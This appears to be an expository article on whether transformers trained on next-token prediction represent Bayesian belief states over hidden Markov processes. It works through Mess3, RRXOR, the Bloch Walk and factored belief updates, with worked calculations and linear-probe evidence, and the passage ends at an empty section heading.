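# Bayesian belief updating as an account of next-token prediction in transformers

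## Background: hidden-state processes, belief updates and transformers

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each symbol that could come next in a sequence. The symbols are called tokens, and in text they are words or pieces of words. Large language models learn mainly through this task, and most of them are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017.

Bayesian belief updating is one account of what happens inside a transformer that predicts well. In this account, tokens come from a process with hidden states. A predictor that knows the process predicts optimally if it keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each token. Researchers usually call this probability distribution a "belief", without implying that the predictor has a mind. The hypothesis is that training on next-token prediction produces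 networks that represent such a distribution in their internal activity.

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind natural text, so nobody can compute the correct belief. Most of the research therefore uses small artificial processes whose probabilities are all known. The experimenter can then calculate the correct belief after any sequence and compare it with what the network represents.

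### Processes with hidden states

The artificial processes are mostly hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves among hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, the Zero-One-Random process, which has three states. It always emits 0 in the first state and moves to the second, always emits 1 in the second and moves to the third, and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability in the third and returns to the first. The output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit.

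An HMM has one token matrix T^(x) for each token x. The entry in row s and column s' is the probability that the process, when in state s, emits x and moves to s'. For the Zero-One-Random process, T^(0) has a 1 in row one, column two, a 1/2 in row three, column one, and zeros everywhere else. Adding up the token matrices gives T, the matrix of moves between states whatever the token, and each row of T sums to one. (Many textbooks attach the token to a state and not to a move. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, note that the two conventions cover the same processes.)

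Predicting such a model's tokens is harder than generating them. The process is always in one definite state when it generates data, but an observer who knows every matrix must still infer that state from the tokens, which usually leave some uncertainty. The belief state represents this uncertainty as a row vector η with one entry per hidden state, where η(s) is the probability of state s given the tokens so far.

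### The belief update

Suppose the current belief is η and the next token turns out to be x. The probability that the process was in s, emitted x and moved to s' is η(s) · T^(x)(s, s'). Earlier tokens do not enter here except through η, because once the state is fixed the past has no further influence on what the process does. Summing over all the states s where the process might have been gives

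Pr(x and s' | past) = Σ_s η(s) T^(x)(s, s'),

which is entry s' of the vector η T^(x). Bayes' rule then says that the probability of s' given the past and the new token is this quantity divided by Pr(x | past):

η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. That sum covers every state the process could have ended up in, so it equals Pr(x | past), the probability the predictor gave x before seeing it. The predictor can therefore use the same calculation to forecast and to update. It forecasts by computing the numerator and its sum for every possible token, then updates by dividing the observed token's numerator by its sum.

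Next-token training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. For the ideal predictor, this probability is the normaliser in the belief update. No predictor has a lower average loss than one that applies the update rule exactly.

If the process has been running for a long time, the belief before any token is the stationary distribution π, which a move leaves unchanged (π = πT). Multiplying π by T^(x₁), T^(x₂) and so on, and normalising only at the end, gives the same belief as normalising at every step. Before normalisation, the entries of the vector sum to the probability of the whole sequence. In the HMM literature, this procedure is called the forward recursion. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, use it as the upper bound against which they measure language models.

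A belief state contains more than the probabilities for the next token. In the Zero-One-Random process, a predictor that has read nothing assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three hidden states and probability 1/2 to the next token being 0. After reading 0 and then 1, it assigns probability 1 to the third state, because only a path ending in that state produces that pair. The next token is still 0 with probability 1/2, but the token after it is now certain to be 0. Two belief states can therefore give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the token after it, so a predictor that kept only the next-token probabilities would make worse predictions later.

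### The Mess3 process

Most of the experiments use a process with the name Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, introduced in a study of how much memory prediction needs. It has three states, A, B and C, and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays where it is with probability y = 1 − 2x. It then emits a token. The token that belongs to the state it has just arrived in (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) has probability α, and the other two have probability β = (1 − α)/2 each. In symbols, the rows of the first token matrix are

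T^(0) = (αy, βx, βx), (αx, βy, βx), (αx, βx, βy),

and the other two matrices follow by moving α to the second or third column.

So α sets how clearly a token points to a state, and x sets how restless the states are. At α = 1/3 all tokens are equally likely from everywhere and carry no information. At x = 1/3 the process draws a fresh state at every step, and the past is useless for predicting the future. The values α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, one of the two settings in Marzen and Crutchfield's paper, lie well away from both. They give β = 0.2, y = 0.7 and these matrices:

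| From state | T^(0): to A, B, C | T^(1): to A, B, C | T^(2): to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.09 |
| B | 0.09, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.42, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.09 |
| C | 0.09, 0.03, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.42 |

By symmetry, the stationary distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, we multiply this distribution by T^(0), which sums each column and divides by three, to get (0.2, 0.067, 0.067). These entries sum to 1/3, as expected, because the three tokens are equally likely at the start. Dividing by that sum gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 gives (0.288, 0.052, 0.052), which sums to 0.392 and normalizes to about (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). The table extends this run of 0s and adds two mixed sequences.

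| Tokens read | Belief in A, B, C | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392 |
| 0 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.433 |
| 0 without end | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.440 |
| 0 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329 |
| 1 0 | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373 |

The run of 0s never makes the predictor certain of A. If p is the belief in A, another 0 changes it to (0.33p + 0.09)/(0.26 + 0.22p). Setting this equal to p gives 0.22p² − 0.07p − 0.09 = 0, whose positive root, 9/11, is the limit of the belief. The limit is below 1 because the process can change state. Even a predictor that was certain of A would have to allow for a 30 per cent chance that the process leaves A before the next token, and after one more 0 its belief in A would fall to 0.875.

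The table also shows that the order of the tokens matters, because 0 then 1 leads to a different belief from 1 then 0. The effect of a token depends on the tokens before it. The first 0 raises the belief in A by 0.27, the second by 0.13, and the third by 0.05.

### The space of beliefs

The entries of a belief are non-negative and sum to one, so a belief over three states has two free numbers and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. The probability of a state is the point's distance from the side opposite that state's corner, divided by the triangle's height. The triangle is an example of a simplex. The simplex for N states has N − 1 dimensions, so it is a line segment for two states and a tetrahedron for four.

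Reading a token moves the belief from one point of the simplex to another. In Mess3, each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. After a 0, the predictor's belief in A lies between 0.35 and 0.875, whatever it believed before. After two tokens, the belief lies in one of nine smaller triangles, one for each pair of tokens, and after three tokens it lies in one of 27. The set of beliefs that long sequences can reach is therefore a fractal, made up of three shrunken copies of itself, each made up of three smaller copies, and so on at every scale.

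Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, give this a rigorous basis by treating the update as an iterated function system, a set of maps from which one is chosen at random at each step. They use Birkhoff's 1957 theorem that a matrix with only positive entries brings any two beliefs closer together by at least a fixed factor, under a suitable measure of distance. For Mess3 with the values above, the factor is about 0.65 per token. Two predictors that start from different beliefs and read the same tokens will therefore soon agree, and the influence of the distant past gradually fades.

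The reachable beliefs of Mess3 do not quite fill the triangle. Marzen and Crutchfield covered the triangle with a grid of small boxes and counted the boxes that contained a reachable belief. As the boxes shrank, the count grew roughly as (1/box width)^1.8. The exponent would be 1 for a line and 2 for a solid triangle. With x = 0.05, the exponent for Mess3 was about 1.9.

In some HMMs, such as the Zero-One-Random process, the current state and the token together determine the next state. A predictor can then identify the true state, after which only a few beliefs recur. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that HMMs usually produce infinitely many beliefs, a fact that goes back to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but predicting its output exactly requires infinitely many memory states. It is a demanding test for a neural network because the intricate figure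 formed by its beliefs is unlikely to appear in the network's activity by accident.

The same algebra works with vectors that are not probabilities. A generalised hidden Markov model keeps the token matrices and the rule that a sequence has the probability η T^(x₁) … T^(xₙ) **1**, but its entries can be any real numbers, including negative ones, so long as every sequence still gets a non-negative probability and the probabilities sum to one. Here **1** is the vector that T leaves unchanged, which need not be a column of ones. *Robust Iterative Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2025) traces a closely related relaxation to the observable operator models that Jaeger proposed in 2000. The normalised vector, called the predictive vector, no longer gives the probabilities of the hidden states, but it still determines the probability of every possible future. Generalised models can describe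 some processes more compactly than HMMs. Riechers and colleagues describe a process with four tokens, the Bloch Walk, that no HMM with finitely many states can generate. A generalised model of it needs only three dimensions, and a single quantum bit could serve as its memory. The Moon process also needs three dimensions, but neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum memory can generate it. A neural network's activations are real numbers, so they need not be limited to ordinary probabilities.

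### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, to which it adds another vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The rest of the network consists of layers that read from the stream and add to it, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture in these terms. If h is the stream at one position, then a layer changes it, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), according to

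h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (MLP output).

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At position d, it adds the weighted sum Σ A(d, s) v(s) to the residual stream, where s ranges only over d and earlier positions, so the output at d cannot depend on later tokens. Each v(s) is a fixed linear function of the residual stream at s. The weights A(d, s) depend on how well a "query" vector at d matches a "key" vector at s; they are never negative, and for each d they sum to one. A layer may have several attention heads, each applying this mechanism with its own matrices.

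The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) puts it, "processes each token position independently in parallel". It can transform the vector at one position in complicated, nonlinear ways, but it has no access to the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

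The transformers in the Mess3 experiments are tiny compared with most language models. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses transformers with a single layer, one or two attention heads and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

### Reading a network's activity

The usual tool for finding a belief with three entries among 64 numbers is a linear probe. The experimenter runs many sequences through the trained network, records the residual-stream vector a for each, and calculates the correct belief b from the token matrices. Linear regression then finds the matrix W and the offset c for which Wa + c comes closest to b on average. If the error is small, the network's activity contains the belief up to a stretch, a rotation and a shift. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from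 the Inside* how researchers studying language, mostly between 2016 and 2019, used this method to test whether they could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations.

Researchers fit a probe using the correct answers, and a regression with enough dimensions can match many of them by chance. Careful studies therefore test the probe on sequences left out of the fit, or repeat the procedure on an untrained network. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the network's later computations use it requires experiments that alter those activations.

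Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. According to Barez and colleagues, Elman applied it to a small recurrent network in 1991 to follow the path of its internal state through a sentence. In the one-layer transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues, with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, three directions out of 64 account for 98 per cent of the variation just before the output. This count measures how much room a representation takes up, but not what the directions stand for. PCA can also overlook a quantity that matters for prediction but varies little, so the two methods work best together.

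### A sequential rule in a parallel network

Belief updating is sequential, since each belief requires the one before it. A recurrent network has the same form, carrying a state along and changing it with every token. A transformer instead processes all positions of its input at once, using a fixed number of layers regardless of input length. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this as a tension between what optimal prediction requires and what the architecture allows.

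*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains how a transformer's depth limits step-by-step belief updating. If a layer computes the belief at position t, the same layer at position t + 1 cannot use it, because each layer takes its input from the layers below. The next belief must therefore be computed at least one layer higher, and so on for each later token. A network that computed every belief from the previous one would run out of layers after as many tokens as it has layers. There are theorems to the same effect. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve the hardest state-tracking problems at arbitrary length if a standard conjecture of complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) holds. One such problem is the shell game, in which one has to follow an object through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

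The obstacle is less severe for belief updating than it first appears. The result concerns exact tracking over unlimited length, and in the shell game every swap permanently affects the answer. In Mess3 the influence of old tokens fades, so a predictor that ignores the distant past loses little accuracy. A transformer can also use all the earlier tokens at every position, so it can compute each belief afresh instead of updating the previous one. And since normalisation can wait until the end, the belief depends on a plain product of matrices, which can be multiplied in any grouping. Eight token matrices can be multiplied in pairs to give four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. In general the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that depth of this order is both necessary and sufficient for a related class of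 problems, and Dai and colleagues arrive at the same order of depth for a transformer that updates a belief with matrices it has estimated from its own input. Proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist but, as Mozer and colleagues stress, not that training finds them. A model with one layer also has too few layers for even three rounds.

Attention most readily computes a sum of vectors, and in the first layer each vector depends on a single position. The exact belief update is a product in which each token's effect depends on the tokens before it. A trained network might approximate this update by adding a separate correction for each token, or by using only the last few tokens. If the process consists of parts, the belief may also split into several smaller ones that update in parallel, as Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose in *Transformers learn factored representations*.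 This reduces the number of dimensions needed, but each smaller belief still requires as many successive updates as before.

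## The case that transformers carry a belief about hidden states

According to the strong version of the belief account, next-token training gives a transformer an internal vector from which a single linear map can recover the whole belief about hidden states, including the parts that don't affect the next-token prediction. The argument for this comes from the theory of optimal prediction and predates transformers. The evidence comes from experiments on small artificial processes, starting with those of Shai and colleagues in 2024.

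### Why an optimal predictor needs the belief

A belief η fixes the probability of every continuation, whatever its length:

Pr(x₁ x₂ … xₙ | past) = η T^(x₁) T^(x₂) … T^(xₙ) **1**.

The past enters this formula only through η, so two contexts that lead to the same belief give the same predictions about the future, however different their tokens are. A predictor can therefore keep η and discard the tokens without losing any predictive information. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

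A sufficient statistic may still contain more information than is necessary for prediction. Suppose we replace state A of Mess3 with two copies that behave identically. A belief over the four states distinguishes the copies, but no future token depends on which one the process is in. *Theory and Algorithms for Hidden Markov Models and Generalized Hidden Markov Models* (Upper, 1997) gives the exact conditions under which two such models produce the same process, and a method for reducing a model to the smallest equivalent generalised HMM. In that smallest model, different vectors always give different predictions about the future.

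Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any hidden states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group together pasts that give the same probabilities for all futures of all lengths, and call each group a causal state. The causal state predicts the future as well as the complete past does. They also proved that, apart from pasts with probability zero, any other grouping that predicts equally well can split causal states but not merge them. This makes the causal states the minimal sufficient statistic, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) still introduces them in those terms. In the smallest model of a process, each belief that a past can produce corresponds to one causal state,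 so Mess3 has infinitely many causal states.

Researchers on planning use the same summary. In a partially observed Markov decision process, an agent has to choose actions without seeing the state of its surroundings. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to this problem in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, note that algorithms based on the agent's belief can find optimal policies without looking at the history, though they require a lot of computation. Prediction is the special case in which there are no actions to choose. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller add that a full belief is intractable to compute or represent in large problems, but an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to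 the true one. The same could hold for neural networks, since the optimality argument applies to perfect predictors and a very good predictor might not need a full belief.

### From needed information to linear storage

Causal states are minimal for predicting futures of all lengths. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor of only the next L tokens could be simpler, because it could merge pasts whose predicted futures differ only after those L tokens. Training on the next token looks like the case L = 1, so it is not obvious why a network should keep more information than that case requires.

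For a recurrent network there is a short proof that it must. Write z for the network's state and f(z, x) for its state after token x. If the next-token probabilities, which the network computes from z alone, are always correct, then by the chain rule

Pr(x₁ x₂ x₃ … | past) = Pr(x₁ | z) · Pr(x₂ | f(z, x₁)) · Pr(x₃ | f(f(z, x₁), x₂)) · …

The right-hand side depends on the past only through z. Two pasts that lead to the same z must therefore give the same predictions for the entire future, so z must differ whenever the belief in the smallest model does. If the network dropped a distinction because it was irrelevant to the next token, it could not recover the distinction when a later token depended on it.

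The proof does not carry over to transformers. Since every position has access to all the earlier tokens, the residual stream at one position could in principle hold only the next-token probabilities, and later positions could compute whatever else is needed from the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that a transformer that predicts as well as possible will hold, somewhere in its layers at each position, all the information the tokens so far give about future tokens.

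Even where the proof applies, it concerns what information the network holds, not how the network stores it. A network could store the cube of each probability, or an arbitrary code for each causal state, and still hold the same information. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved one of the 2024 tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The output layer does not force linear storage either, because the scores it computes linearly from the rescaled residual stream are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. Shai and colleagues therefore describe linear storage as a non-trivial empirical finding.

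Theory does help explain how a network that sees only tokens could represent beliefs about the states of a particular generator. Infinitely many HMMs can produce any given process, and the data don't reveal which one the experimenter used. But the formula at the start of this section is linear in the predictive vector η, so if one vector lies halfway between two others, the probability it gives to each future is also halfway between theirs. Riechers and colleagues conclude that, up to a linear transformation, the arrangement of the beliefs depends only on the process, whichever HMM generates it. A probe fitted to the beliefs of the smallest model therefore tests for a structure that the data determine. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces it.

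### The first test: Mess3

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. Tokens are more informative and the states change less often than in the worked example above. A single 0 token raises the belief in state A from 0.33 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

The model had a 64-dimensional residual stream and four layers, each with one attention head of dimension 8 and an MLP of width 256. Its context was ten tokens long. Training ran for a million epochs, with 64 newly generated sequences in each batch. The only objective was next-token prediction, and the model never received a hidden state or a belief as input or target.

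The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the residual stream after the last layer, using every position of every possible input. With three tokens, there are 59,049 sequences of length ten, or 88,572 contexts including shorter ones. The probe identified a plane in the 64-dimensional space. The activations projected onto that plane closely resembled the fractal of Mess3 beliefs, and each context was near its correct place in the fractal.

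Several controls deal with the worry that a flexible probe might have drawn the figure itself.

- During training, the fractal emerged gradually from an unstructured cloud. The error of the probe fell as it did so, and lower prediction loss went with a better fit.
- A probe fitted to only 20 per cent of the contexts did about as well on the other 80 per cent. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 random splits.
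- When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link with the inputs, the probe sent every context to the centre of the triangle.

These controls are convincing evidence that the probe's fit is not due to chance. A linear probe has only 65 adjustable numbers for each probability it predicts, far too few to fit tens of thousands of points by chance. But the controls cannot show that the network stores more than its next prediction, because in Mess3 the three next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly. If p is the believed probability of state A, the next token is 0 with probability 0.11375 + 0.65875p, and the same formula links the other states and tokens. The probe might therefore be recovering the belief from the network's next-token prediction alone.

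### Random-Random-XOR: different beliefs, one prediction

The second process in the 2024 study, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), removes this ambiguity. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so the regularity appears only in groups of three. The generator has five hidden states: the start of a triple, "the first bit was 0", "the first bit was 1", "the next token must be 0" and "the next token must be 1".

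In the start state and the two first-bit states, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the states differ in what follows. If the first bit was 0, the next two tokens are certain to be equal. If it was 1, they are certain to differ. At the start of a triple, all four pairs are equally likely. In general the probability that the next token is 1 equals

1/2 + (η(must be 1) − η(must be 0))/2,

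a single number, whereas a belief over five states has four free numbers.

A predictor that isn't told where the triples begin passes through further beliefs while inferring this from the tokens, which brings the total to 36. After a single 0, for instance, it can rule out the state "the first bit was 1", but it still gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next token. After a second 0, it gives another 0 a probability of 2/3.

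Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and applied the same regression. No single layer, including the last, contained the belief geometry. When they joined the activations of all the layers at a position into one long vector, a linear map recovered the beliefs well.

They then measured how far apart the network's representations were for pairs of belief states, and compared this with the distance between the true beliefs and the distance between the true next-token probabilities. R², the share of the variation that a straight-line relation accounts for, was 0.95 for beliefs and 0.31 for next-token probabilities. For Mess3, both kinds of distance matched well, as expected.

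The failure of the last layer makes sense given how a transformer works. At position t, the stream after the final layer goes only to the output, which for RRXOR depends on just one of the belief's four numbers. Attention at later positions reads the stream at t as it enters each layer, so any information at t that is useful for later predictions has to be present before the final layer. After that, the network can discard whatever the output at t doesn't use. Shai and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that distant tokens are best predicted from intermediate layers.

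Theory gives less reason to expect the RRXOR result, in which the belief is spread over several layers and no single layer holds it. The network may compute different parts of the belief at different depths. This spread also makes the evidence for a unified belief weaker than in Mess3, since the probe assembles a vector that does not exist at any one place in the network. The risk of a chance fit is also higher, because ten binary tokens allow at most 2,046 contexts and joining the layers multiplies the number of inputs to the probe. RRXOR is still the more important result for the strong claim, because a network that kept only its next-token probabilities would have given the opposite pattern of distances.

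### Beliefs that are not probabilities

In both processes, the smallest model is an ordinary HMM, so the predictive vector is a probability distribution. The 2024 work seemed to imply that activations should form a simplex. The *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025), from the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, calls this "quite the restriction". Riechers and colleagues tested processes whose smallest models are not HMMs.

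The main example is the four-token Bloch Walk. Its predictive vector is (1, b_x, b_z), where (b_x, b_z) is a point in a disc of radius one. This disc is a slice through the Bloch ball, the standard picture of the states of one quantum bit. The data are ordinary random tokens, and training involves no quantum mechanics.

The researchers specified the process by two parameters, 1 and √51. With these values, the matrices reduce to a simple rule. Let k = 2√51/52, or about 0.275. Token 0 has probability (1 + k b_z)/4, and after reading it the predictor moves to

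b_z' = (b_z + k)/(1 + k b_z) and b_x' = −0.96 b_x/(1 + k b_z).

For token 1, k changes sign. Tokens 2 and 3 work the same way, with b_x and b_z swapped. The starting point is the centre of the disc, where all four tokens are equally likely.

| Tokens read | b_x | b_z | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.269 |
| 0 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.285 |
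| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0 2 | 0.275 | −0.264 | 0.232 |
| 2 0 | −0.264 | 0.275 | 0.269 |

A 1 directly after a 0 exactly cancels the 0's contribution. A 2 after a 0 reverses the sign of that contribution, making another 0 less likely than it was at the start. These effects are faint, since the probability of any token always stays between 0.18 and 0.32.

Long sequences tend to move the point towards the rim of the disc, where the states of certainty lie. This gives a rough idea of why no finite HMM can generate the process. In a finite HMM, every belief is a mixture of finitely many states of certainty, one for each hidden state, so it lies inside a shape with finitely many corners. The Bloch Walk's states of certainty form a circle, which no finite set of corners can reproduce.

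The Moon process, for which a finite quantum memory is also too small, has three tokens, a, b and c. An a resets the predictive vector to a fixed value. After that, with the parameters that Riechers and colleagues used, the vector depends only on

s = (number of b's) − 0.693 × (number of c's),

counted since the last a. Apart from a normalising factor, it equals (eˢ, −1 − s, −1), so the predictive vectors lie along a curve. Another a is impossible when s = 0, and it becomes possible as soon as s moves away from zero in either direction.

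Riechers and colleagues trained four kinds of network on each of four processes: Mess3, the Bloch Walk, the Moon process and another quantum process called FRDN. The transformer had four layers, each with four attention heads, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The contexts were eight tokens long. They concatenated the activations from all four layers, fitted a linear probe to them, giving more weight to more likely contexts, and compared the results with those from untrained networks.

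The probes recovered the fractal for Mess3, the disc for the Bloch Walk and the curves for the Moon process. Untrained networks gave a much larger error in each case. The overall geometry also matched. For these three processes, comparing the angles between pairs of true predictive vectors with the angles between the recovered vectors gave an R² between 0.99 and 1.00. In the networks trained on the Bloch Walk, the probe's error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 epochs. It also tended to be lower in later layers, and joining all the layers gave particularly accurate results.

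The researchers also tested whether the networks had learned only a conventional approximation. A predictor that uses only the last three tokens of the Bloch Walk has 4³ = 64 possible states, so a 64-dimensional network could give each state its own dimension. The networks did not represent these states well, with an R² between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. This is evidence against a lookup table of recent triples, but weaker evidence against networks that combine recent tokens in some other way. Testing that possibility requires longer sequences.

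These processes add to RRXOR by showing that the linear geometry is not limited to probability distributions, but most of them do little to distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions. In the Bloch Walk, the probabilities of tokens 0 and 2 give b_z and b_x directly, much as the next-token probabilities in Mess3 give the belief. FRDN is an exception because it has only two tokens, so its next-token distribution is one number, while its predictive vector has three free numbers. The trained networks represented this vector too. However, the token a resets the predictor in FRDN, and only the number of b's since then matters. Eight-token contexts therefore produce at most sixteen different predictive vectors, which are much easier to match than a fractal.

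For the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, there is no finite set of hidden states to which the network could be assigning probabilities. The strong claim is therefore best stated in terms of predictive vectors, which are beliefs about hidden states in the ordinary sense only when the smallest model is an HMM.

### Evidence from recurrent networks

The 2025 study also tested a plain recurrent network and two recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, with gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each token. All three represented the predictive vectors linearly for all four processes. Keenan Pepper had already found in June 2024 that recurrent networks represent the belief geometry of Mess3 and RRXOR.

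It is less surprising that recurrent networks contain the information, since the chain-rule proof requires it of any perfect predictor. The proof does not require the information to be encoded linearly, but the recurrent networks encoded it that way too. Transformers and recurrent networks move information between positions in very different ways, so a shared geometry probably comes from the task and training rather than from attention. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (2026) reports the same outcome for the same four architectures on classical, quantum and more general processes, but its design is so close to the 2025 study's that it adds little independent support.

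Riechers and colleagues describe the geometry as universal across architectures. They published sixteen networks, one for each combination of architecture and process, all trained with the same random seed. These networks show that the result does not depend on one architecture, but they give little evidence of how often training might lead to a different solution.

### Limits of the evidence

The most direct limit is that Shai and colleagues, by their own account, showed that the network represents beliefs but did not test whether a circuit inside it carries out Bayesian updates.

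The processes were also very simple. The ones in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. All were stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that those statistics can all be estimated from one long sample. Text has neither property in any clear sense, because a new document may have a different author or subject. Shai and colleagues expect their framework to extend to such data, and point out that an HMM with infinitely many states can represent any source of token sequences. The theory also mainly concerns optimal predictors, and language models don't predict optimally.

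Size is a more serious difficulty for the strong claim. Shai and colleagues take their results to suggest that a model with minimal loss needs as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest generating model has states. This inference assumes that beliefs are stored linearly, and Goldstein's hand-built network shows that a perfect predictor need not store them that way. If the inference holds, no existing transformer could carry a complete belief about a realistic source, since even the belief for a board game would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A transformer that represents beliefs in such a domain must compress them, and the 2024 study does not establish what the compressed form keeps and discards.

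## When one belief update splits into several local updates

One way to compress a belief is to keep a small belief about each part of the source instead of one large belief about every combination of the parts' states. The 2026 paper on factored representations by Shai and colleagues gives a condition under which this loses no information. The condition concerns the token matrices, and parts that run independently can still fail to meet it.

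### Two factors, one token

Suppose two processes run side by side, and each emits a sub-token, 0 or 1, at every step. The visible token stands for the pair: A for (0, 0), B for (0, 1), C for (1, 0) and D for (1, 1). A predictor sees only the letters, and the letters themselves don't show that B and D have the same second sub-token.

The hidden state of the whole process is a pair (s₁, s₂), so a belief about the whole has one entry for every pair. If the predictor has belief η₁ about factor 1 and η₂ about factor 2, and the two are uncorrelated, then the probability of a pair is η₁(s₁) η₂(s₂). The vector of all these products is the tensor product η₁ ⊗ η₂. With two states per factor,

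(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd).

A belief of this form is a product state. A belief with four entries has this form exactly when the first entry times the last equals the second times the third.

Matrices combine in the same way. The entry of T₁ ⊗ T₂ for a move from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁', s₂') is T₁(s₁, s₁') T₂(s₂, s₂'). If the factors move and emit independently, this is the probability that both make these moves and emit their parts of the token. Token B, for which the first factor emits 0 and the second emits 1, therefore has the matrix T₁^(0) ⊗ T₂^(1). Shai and colleagues call a process conditionally independent if each of its token matrices is a tensor product of one matrix per factor.

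### Why the update splits

Let the current belief be η₁ ⊗ η₂ and let the next token x have the matrix T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x). The ordinary update begins by multiplying the belief by the matrix. The entry of the result for the pair (s₁', s₂') is

Σ_(s₁, s₂) η₁(s₁) η₂(s₂) T₁^(x)(s₁, s₁') T₂^(x)(s₂, s₂').

Two of the four terms involve only s₁ and the other two only s₂, so the double sum is a product of two single sums:

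[Σ_(s₁) η₁(s₁) T₁^(x)(s₁, s₁')] · [Σ_(s₂) η₂(s₂) T₂^(x)(s₂, s₂')].

The brackets are entries of η₁T₁^(x) and η₂T₂^(x). The numerator of the update is therefore (η₁T₁^(x)) ⊗ (η₂T₂^(x)), which is again a tensor product.

The normaliser is the sum of the numerator's entries over all pairs. Adding up every product of an entry from one vector with an entry from another gives the same result as multiplying the two vectors' sums, so the normaliser is (η₁T₁^(x)**1**)(η₂T₂^(x)**1**). Dividing the numerator by it gives

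η' = [η₁T₁^(x) / (η₁T₁^(x)**1**)] ⊗ [η₂T₂^(x) / (η₂T₂^(x)**1**)].

Each bracket is the ordinary belief update for one factor. Neither contains the other factor's belief, so the two updates can run in parallel. The new belief is also a product state, so if every token matrix is a tensor product, a belief that starts as a product state remains one after every token. With more than two factors, we can split off one, treat the rest as a single factor, and repeat the argument. The proof uses only sums and products, so it also covers predictive vectors with negative entries.

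When the token is a combination of sub-tokens, each normaliser is the probability that the predictor assigned to one factor's sub-token, and the product of the normalisers is the probability of the whole token. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the training loss is a sum of one term per factor. For the same reason, each factor can add its own contribution to a token's output score, which suits a transformer's softmax output.

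### How much room the split saves

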